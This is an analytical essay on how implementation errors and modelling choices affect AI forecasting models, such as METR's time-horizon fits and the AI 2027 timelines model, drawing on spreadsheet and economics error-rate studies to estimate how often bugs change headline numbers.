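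Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, defends posterior predictive checks with an extreme case. The prior for an unknown quantity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The only observation is 500, with a standard error of 1. The posterior mean is then 499.95, so simulated observations fall above and below 500 about equally often, and the p-value is 0.486. A check against the prior gives a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁷. Gelman prefers the posterior check's result because the estimate is good and the prior hardly affects it.

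The epidemiologist Sander Greenland disagreed in an email exchange that Gelman published as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014). An observation of 500 would make Greenland suspect a recording error, perhaps of orders of magnitude, which the posterior check would hide. For a reviewer looking for implementation errors, Greenland has the better argument. If METR's program treated task times recorded in seconds as minutes, every time horizon would be 60 times too long, but the curve would fit just as well.

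Gelman replies more broadly that the check should show how a model misfits the data, rather than decide whether to reject it. He assumes that all models are false, so he has little interest in rejecting them at a fixed error rate and prefers graphs that show where the simulated and real data differ. He reads a p-value of 0.4 as a 40% chance, if the model is right, that a new dataset will have a larger value of T. *Rejoinder* (2008) objects that casual users will assume the p-values are spread evenly.

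Gelman also gives an example in which the check is useless because it compares the model almost entirely with itself. Of 1,000 values, 990 are missing, and the program fills them in from the model before calculating the statistic.

### Data the model has not seen

The most direct way to avoid using the data twice is to fit the model to one part and check it against the rest. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, tested this on a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients. When the prior was too loose, the model fitted both the pattern and the noise. It passed the ordinary check but failed the check on held-out data. Holding out data leaves less data for fitting the model.

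In leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst predicts each observation from all the others and records where it falls in its predicted distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model is good, these positions should be spread almost evenly. However, the fits share nearly all their data, so the positions are not independent. Tesso and Vehtari found that the curve of these positions varies less than it would if they were independent. The limits that Säilynoja and colleagues designed for independent ranks are therefore too wide here and can hide a misfit.

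Cross-validation also gives a score for comparing models. The program takes the natural logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the left-out observations, then adds them up. If one model gives each of 100 observations a probability 5% higher than another model does, its score is 4.9 points higher.

### Prior predictive checks and forward models

A prior predictive check follows the same steps as a posterior one but draws the parameters from the prior. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) describes the prior check as a way to see whether researchers' priors match what they know about the subject.

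The Monte Carlo runs of a forward model are already draws of this kind, so a reviewer can apply the check without extra software. She picks a quantity that the authors have views about and compares those views with what the runs imply. The backcast that exposed the *AI 2027* bug worked this way. It showed that the simulated pace of research in 2022 contradicted what the forecasters believed. A forward model isn't fitted to data, so its parameters can't adjust to hide such a conflict.

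### Four growth curves for METR's data

A reanalysis of METR's time-horizon data in 2026 found that very different forecasts can fit equally well. The author of *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used item response theory, a method that examiners use to place students and exam questions on one scale. Each AI has an ability. Each task has a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. In the model,

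log odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty).

In the refit, a task's difficulty increases linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, plus a random amount for each task. METR's fit assumes that all tasks of the same length are equally hard, but the refit showed large differences between them. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

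The AIs' abilities follow a curve over time, again with some random variation. The author tried four curves, and the table gives the average dates at which each reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. The 125-year horizon is Lifland's requirement for an Automated Coder in the AI Futures Model.

| Growth in ability | Effect on time horizons | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
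| Quadratic | Doublings get faster | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | Doublings can get faster or slower | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | Growth levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear curve has a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's estimate of about four months. The dates are also consistent with a 4.3-month doubling time. Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings, or about 45 months, and the two dates are 46 months apart.

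The cross-validation scores of the four curves differ by at most about 6 points. With 3,000 results, for example, a 6-point gap means that one model typically gives each result a probability only 0.2% higher than the other does. Such scores can separate models when the data are informative. A data science student who commented on the post compared three distributions for the time people take on a task, and the best beat the worst by 122 points.

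Leaving out one result at a time is an easy test for a growth curve to pass. If the program leaves out one of GPT-5's results, the others still determine GPT-5's ability, whichever curve connects it to later AIs. A harder test would leave out all the results of the newest AIs and predict them from those of the older ones.

Even that might not settle the question soon, because METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress on the linear curve.

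Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that METR also had data on AIs going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law to fit all of the data best. The author responded with an update that added GPT-5.2 to the main analysis and, in an appendix, refitted the curves to the old and new data together. In the combined fit, the scores differed by only about 3 points, but the older AIs introduced a bend that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

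The student later fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. In this fit, the bend falls in early 2024 and ability grows more than seven times as fast afterwards. It matched the data about as well as a single straight line did.

Other researchers have fitted different curves to much the same data. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons to estimate when growth begins to slow. *BRIDGE* (2026) applies a similar item-response model to several benchmarks and finds exponential growth, with the 50% horizon doubling about every six months.

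### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

The refit's other main claim is that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The author distinguishes between an AI's success on a task of average difficulty for its length and its average success on all tasks of that length. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) on a task of average difficulty. If its odds are eight times better on half of the real tasks and eight times worse on the other half, its success rates are 97% and 33%. These average only 65%, so the tasks would have to be shorter for the AI to average 80%.

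The post describes METR's figure as roughly the first kind. Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to results from all tasks, hard and easy, so its figure is closer to the second. The author agreed that the description was wrong but doubted that the figure was of the second kind either. The updated post still contains the original description.

For one AI, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the refit gives an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and 5 minutes on all tasks. METR's estimate was 42 minutes. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent AIs. He suspected that the refit's horizons were so short because it does not distinguish tasks that people have completed from tasks whose length METR only estimated. Errors in those estimates then look like differences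 in difficulty.

Programs that use different definitions should give different answers, so the disagreement is not evidence of a bug. It also changes the forecasts less than it changes the horizons. Counting all tasks instead of only those of average difficulty delays the linear curve's dates by 20 months and the quadratic curve's by about 10.

### Failures on easy tasks

Correct code can also fail a predictive check. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AIs occasionally fail them. If the curve puts the probability of success at 99.9%, a single failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9. The same failure lowers it by only 3.5 if a flatter curve puts the probability at 97%, so a few unexpected failures can flatten the whole fitted curve.

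METR demonstrated the effect by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The altered AI does at least as well on every task, yet its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours. The code does what METR intended, but a tester who expected better results never to shorten a horizon would suspect a bug.

METR then tried curves that allow for such failures, including one that never rises above 99.5%, and methods that assume no particular curve. For recent AIs, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The 35% reduction is larger than the effect of the penalty term, which was at most 20%.

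Cross-validation only partly settles which curve is best. When METR held out one task family at a time, the shared-slope model mentioned earlier predicted the held-out results best. METR's standard curve and several alternatives predicted them less well, and about equally well as each other.

Nguyen and Fithian improved on the shared slope by replacing the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that is the same for every AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR had also tried flexible curves, but they did not improve on the shared slope, probably because METR fitted a separate curve for each AI.

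### Noise in the task lengths

These fits also treat the human time for each task as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates made without a successful attempt are within a factor of four. The longest task times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which would make the 50% horizons of the best AIs too long.

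METR estimated how much this matters by adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the estimate very uncertain and cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. The adjustment also brought four curves to within about an hour of one another, so some of the earlier gap between them may have come from noise.

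Other errors in the human times could push the horizons up. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Even the doubling time could change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

### Bugs that leave the fit almost unchanged

A predictive check would probably not have caught METR's penalty term. The fitted curve always matched the AI's weighted number of successes, so a check of that total could not have failed. A check of the longest tasks would have been little more likely to catch it. In the invented suite from the section on METR, an AI with a true horizon of 12 hours succeeds on 42% of the 18-hour tasks, and the curve with the penalty predicts 46%. With one attempt at each of 20 such tasks, the observed share typically varies by 11 percentage points,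 which is enough to hide the 4-point difference.

The Bayesian refit may contain an error that no check of fit could find. It gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty. On the same definition, the linear curve reaches one month in February 2029. The horizon doubles 11.2 times in those 48 months, from 21 minutes to about 800 hours. That is close to a calendar month (730 hours) but almost five times METR's working month (167 hours), so the refit may use calendar months where it should use working months.

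This is not proof, because an individual AI can be above or below the trend. But starting from the 110 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an even higher figure, nearly 1,000 hours. If the refit does use calendar months, switching to working months would bring the linear curve's dates forward by about nine months. The choice of month affects only the conversion from abilities to dates, which comes after the fit, so a reviewer would have to look for it in the code.

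## How often implementation errors change headline numbers

The earlier sections described several faults in published AI models. The table also includes two cases that were not implementation errors, for comparison.

| Model | Kind of error | Found by | Check | Time after publication | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* arrival date | Implementation error | titotal | Backcast | 2 months | 9 months later |
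| *AI 2027* graph of time horizons | Implementation and reporting errors | The forecasters | Not stated | Several months | None on the arrival date |
| METR's time horizons | Implementation error | METR | Not stated | Up to a year | Up to 20% shorter for recent AIs |
| Chinchilla formula | Numerical failure | Besiroglu and colleagues | Refit to rebuilt data | 2 years | From 70 tokens per parameter to 20 |
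| AI Futures Model, charts | Not stated | The forecasters | Not stated | 9 days | Slightly later |
| AI Futures Model, effective compute | Approximation that became inaccurate | The forecasters | Not stated | About 8 months | Later, by an unknown amount |
| Full Takeoff Model | Wrong input value | John Crox | Rerun with newer data | 2 years | From 2043 to 2030 |
| "Dissolving" AI Risk | Disputed specification | Readers | Other ways of averaging | In the online discussion | From 1.6% to 9.6% or 17.3% |

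### Why the known cases are not a sample

This list cannot give an error rate, because nobody has counted the models that readers checked and found correct. People who check a forecaster's code and find nothing wrong seldom write about it. Four serious errors would be alarming if readers had checked five models, but much less so if they had checked a hundred.

Popular models with public code also get more scrutiny. Few people would rebuild the data behind an obscure forecast, as Besiroglu and colleagues did for the Chinchilla formula, and nobody outside a company can check its private spreadsheets.

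Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals, which had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. The study's researchers estimated that the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

The known errors are also unusual. Authors tend to fix a bug that crashes the program or gives an absurd date before anyone else sees it, but a bug that moves the answer from one reasonable date to another can go unnoticed indefinitely. The *AI 2027* bug implied something impossible about the past, which is how titotal found it. A bug of the same size without such an implication might still be there.

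### Spreadsheets

Other fields have measured error rates more systematically. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) combined six sets of inspections covering 85 spreadsheets in everyday use. The inspectors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. Commercial auditing firms carried out most of the inspections, which took several days per spreadsheet.

The share of spreadsheets found to contain errors depends on how thoroughly auditors checked them. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but most of the older audits used methods that were unlikely to catch a majority of errors. The more recent audits generally used better methods and found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets. Audits also defined errors differently, and some counted only serious ones.

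Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, adds that the samples of audited spreadsheets may be biased in either direction. An organisation may send auditors the spreadsheets it already distrusts, or the ones it values most, which people have probably checked before.

A high rate per spreadsheet is compatible with careful work. If a proportion p of the formulas are wrong and the errors are independent, a spreadsheet with n different formulas contains at least one error with probability

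1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has 100 formulas and each independently has a 1% chance of containing an error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 63%. Panko reports that inspectors in industry found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of program code, and that people building spreadsheets in laboratory studies made errors in 3.9% of cells.

People are worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. According to Panko, a single inspector typically finds 20% to 40% of the errors in software. In nine spreadsheet experiments, the average was 60%. An audit that finds nothing is therefore fairly weak evidence that a program is correct, especially if only one person carried it out.

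### Published research

Economics papers are a closer comparison for fitted models. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur (2026) reports that teams of researchers re-examined 110 papers from 12 leading journals. The teams had the original data and code, and spent an average of 13 working days on each paper. They found coding errors in about 25% of the papers. The count included mistakes such as duplicated observations or a mislabelled treatment variable, and mismatches between the code and the article, but excluded minor problems such as missing software packages.

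The true rate is probably higher, since the teams may have missed some errors and only about 30% of the papers came with both the raw data and the code that prepared it. The papers were also not a random sample, though few teams chose one because they already doubted it. All the journals required authors to share their data and code, and authors who expect others to read their code may be more careful.

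After discussion, no authors still denied that the errors existed, though Brodeur notes that some disputed their importance. The same happened in the exchange over *AI 2027*.

When a team reran a paper's code in a newer version of the programming language R, which generates random numbers differently by default, about half of the paper's main claims no longer held. This case is especially relevant to Monte Carlo simulation. If a result depends on which random numbers the computer draws, that is a numerical failure, and fixing the random seed hides it. Forecasters can check for this by repeating the simulation with several seeds.

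A well-known spreadsheet error in economics is in a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff on government debt and growth. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) cites the paper's widely quoted finding, which was wrong partly because a spreadsheet left out some of the data. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin circulated their critique three years after the 2010 paper appeared. Like the AI cases, this error is famous because the paper was influential, so it is weak evidence of how common such errors are. The faulty health-economic models described earlier are also weak evidence, because reviewers picked them to illustrate their tests.

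### Errors that change the answer

Many errors make no practical difference. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two experienced auditors independently told Panko that only about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. That figure is their impression rather than a count. The accounting firm KPMG counted only errors that would matter to decision makers and still found them in 91% of the spreadsheets it audited. The two figures are compatible if an error can matter to a decision without making the spreadsheet useless.

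Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) provide the most useful evidence in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, because they corrected each error and measured how much the result changed. They audited 25 spreadsheets from volunteers in five organisations. Two researchers checked each spreadsheet separately, then asked its developer about everything that looked wrong. Of the 381 suspicious items, 117 were errors.

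Sixteen of the 25 spreadsheets contained at least one error. In 11 of them, correcting an error changed a result, and in eight it changed a result by more than 10%. Because the sample is small, the true share of spreadsheets with errors that change a result by more than 10% could be anywhere from about 17% to 52%.

Forty-seven of the 117 errors had no effect, often because a formula referred to a wrong cell that happened to contain the same number as the right one. Such an error could still affect the results if somebody later changed an input.

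| Evidence | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 85 spreadsheets, Panko | Any error, by varying definitions | 94% |
| 25 spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues | Any error that the developer confirmed | 64% |
| The same 25 spreadsheets | An error that changed a result by more than 10% | 32% |
| 110 papers, Brodeur | A coding error, or a mismatch between code and article | About 25% |
| 23 analyses that Brodeur's teams recoded | A major difference from the original result | 13% |

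The 32% is probably too high for headline numbers. Many of the spreadsheets had hundreds or thousands of results, and Powell and colleagues had to judge which cell to measure. An error that changes one of those results may leave the most important one unchanged. They suggest that developers already watch the key outputs closely and correct the errors that affect them, so the remaining errors tend to be in less important places. A forecasting program usually has one main output, which its author has looked at many times.

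The 13% has different weaknesses. Most of the teams that recoded an analysis looked at the original code as they worked, so they could have copied its mistakes. A difference could also come from the software rather than an error by the authors.

### An estimate for AI models

These studies allow a rough estimate. Suppose a forecasting program has 300 lines, like the one for *AI 2027*, and each line is about as likely to be wrong as a spreadsheet formula. In Powell and colleagues' study, 19 of the 113 errors with a measurable percentage effect, or 17%, changed a result by at least 10%. Suppose also that each error in the program has the same chance of changing the headline number by that much, and that errors are independent.

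| Share of lines with an error | Basis | Chance of any error | Chance that the headline number moves by 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Ord and colleagues' guess for a simple calculation | 26% | 5% |
| 0.4% | Lowest rate in the field audits that Pryor cites | 70% | 18% |
| 1% | Within the 0.8–1.8% that Powell and colleagues found earlier | 95% | 40% |

The middle row suggests that about one published model in five has a headline number off by at least 10% because of an implementation error or a numerical failure. For an arrival date, the 10% is measured against the time from publication to that date. The *AI 2027* median was 28 months away when the forecast appeared, so a shift of three months would count. The share of models could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 40%, which includes both the 32% and the 13% in the previous table.

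The assumption of independence probably makes the estimate too high. Errors tend to cluster. Two of the spreadsheets that Powell and colleagues studied contained 66 of the 117 errors. The spreadsheets had 4.7 errors on average, so the same calculation predicts that an error would change a result by at least 10% in about 55% of them. The actual figure was 32%.

Because errors cluster, finding one is a reason to look for more. After correcting the penalty term, METR wrote that such a mistake "naturally raises concerns that there might be others" and reviewed the rest of its analysis. The code for the graph in *AI 2027* had two bugs of its own.

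Other considerations point to a higher rate. Audits count only the errors that auditors find. Some forecasting programs are much longer than 300 lines. For a 2,000-line program, even the lowest error rate in the table gives a 29% chance of a shift of 10% or more, although each error may matter less in a larger program. Many spreadsheets have been in use for years, while a new forecast often comes from code that only its authors have read.

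The estimate also leaves out errors in published results that a model uses as inputs. If a forecast has an 18% chance of a serious error and also relies on two fitted results, each with an independent 10% chance of distorting the forecast by at least 10%, the overall chance of a serious error rises to about 34%.

The error rates in the table come mostly from work done before AI auditing tools existed. These tools should lower the rates for new models if forecasters use them.

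### What a possible error does to a reported risk

The next table applies the formula from Ord and colleagues, introduced at the start, to a calculation with a 20% chance of being wrong.

| Reported risk | Risk if the calculation is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One in 10,000 | About one in 48,000 |
| One in a million | One in 1,000 | About one in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 8.2% |
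| 10% | 30% | 14% |

In the first two rows, the overall risk is 21 and 201 times the reported one. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so the reported figure hardly affects it. In the last two rows, the overall risk stays fairly close to the reported 10%. Even if a catastrophe is certain whenever the calculation is wrong, the overall risk is 28%, less than three times the reported figure.

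If a model reports a risk of one in a million, correcting an error can lower that figure by at most one in a million but can raise it by almost 100 percentage points. The reverse holds for a reported risk of 99.9999%, which a correction can lower substantially but barely raise. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that an error could just as easily have made the risk look too high as too low.

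Most published estimates of catastrophe from AI are high enough that the correction is small. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 essay, describes the claimed probabilities as "very far from tiny". An author who dismissed the risk as one in a million would need much stronger evidence that the calculation was right than an author who reported 10%.

Timelines models do produce small probabilities, in the tails of their distributions. In August 2026, the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up research by a factor of 1.7 by November, and the forecasters' best estimate for November was then 1.7. Suppose a reader had put the chance of a serious flaw in the model at 20%, counting wrong assumptions as well as bugs, and the chance of such a speed-up at 30% if there was one. The overall probability would have been

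0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30% = 9.2%.

Flawed versions of the model account for 6 of those 9.2 percentage points, so learning of the speed-up raises the probability of a serious flaw from 20% to about 65%. This calculation doesn't distinguish flaws in the code from flaws in the assumptions.

A second model reduces the problem if its errors are independent of the first's. If each has a 20% chance of being wrong, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to expect a higher figure in practice.

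### Which way errors lean

If authors check their code more carefully when a result surprises them, the errors they miss will tend to support what they already believed. Ferman and Finamor tested this on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants read about six real trials in which a type of teaching programme had improved test scores, then analysed data from an invented trial of a similar programme. The data marked missing scores with the number 99, as the documentation explained.

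An applicant who forgot to remove the 99s found a clear effect when the true effect was about zero. The false effect was positive, as the earlier trials suggested, for a randomly chosen half of the applicants and negative for the other half. A later question swapped the directions so that neither group had an unfair advantage.

Of the applicants whose false result was positive, only 7.8% noticed the problem. In the comparison Ferman and Finamor had planned, the share who noticed was 1.0 percentage point higher when the result was negative, a difference that could easily be chance. They later added a more precise comparison that also used the second question, and it gave an increase of 1.4 points, with a p-value of about 0.05. They describe this as an increase of almost 20%, which is correct in relative terms, but the evidence for it is weak.

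More than nine in ten applicants missed the error, even when the result contradicted everything they had just read. All applicants in the main analysis had shown that they could run a regression.

An effect of this size would hardly bias published results. Suppose errors are equally likely to push a result toward or away from what authors expect, and authors catch 7.8% of the first kind and 9.2% of the second. Then 50.4% of the surviving errors support the authors' expectations. That share would reach two-thirds if authors caught, for example, 10% of the errors that support their expectations and 55% of those that don't.

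That is possible for forecasters, who may work on a model for months and have a public position to defend. The job applicants had no stake in whether the teaching programme worked. The *AI 2027* bug only partly fits this explanation, because it moved the median into 2027, the year in the scenario's title, but further from Lifland's own median.

The known AI cases are too few to show whether errors tend to go in one direction. Four of the errors made AI progress look faster or its arrival earlier: the interpolation bug, METR's penalty term (for the strongest AIs) and the two faults in the AI Futures Model. The Chinchilla error made arrival look later in a model that used the formula. If each error were equally likely to go either way, at least four of five would go the same way 38% of the time. Three of the four come from overlapping teams of forecasters, who could have made similar mistakes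 for similar reasons.

Readers also introduce a bias when they pay most attention to striking results. Suppose ten models should all give a median of 2032, but errors move one to 2028 and another to 2036. The model with the earliest date is then wrong, and it is also the most likely to make the news. Authors' checks may have the opposite bias, towards expected results, and the net effect is unknown.

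### Bugs compared with changes of judgement

In most of the known cases, changing an assumption or an input moves the result more than correcting a bug does.

| Model | Known bug | Changes of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, simpler model | 9 months | 18 months from the other revisions |
| *AI 2027*, more complex model | Same bug, effect not published | 5 years between forecasters' inputs |
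| METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 20% | Up to 35% from the choice of curve, 40% from leaving out public tasks |
| Full Takeoff Model | None known | 13 years |
| "Dissolving" AI Risk | None known | From 1.6% to 17.3% |

Forecasters can disagree about a single input by far more than this. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* cites a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whose median estimate of the computing power needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. Kokotajlo considered that estimate far too high.

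Bugs in published models tend to move headline numbers less than changes of judgement do, partly because of how people find errors. A bug that moved an arrival date by 30 years would usually make the author suspicious, so it would seldom reach publication. A change of judgement can move the date that far without anyone suspecting a mistake, because the author made it on purpose.

The possibility of a bug also adds little to the uncertainty of a forecast that is already uncertain. Suppose a model has an 18% chance of containing an error that moves its date by nine months, in either direction with equal probability. The error has a standard deviation of

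9 × √0.18 = 3.8 months.

If the forecast's own standard deviation is 24 months, and the two sources of uncertainty are independent, the total standard deviation rises to 24.3 months. A bug matters more to someone who wants to know whether AI will arrive before a particular date, such as the end of 2027, when the median is close to that date.

The Chinchilla formula is the main exception. Correcting it moved the median of one timelines model by ten years, more than most changes of judgement did.
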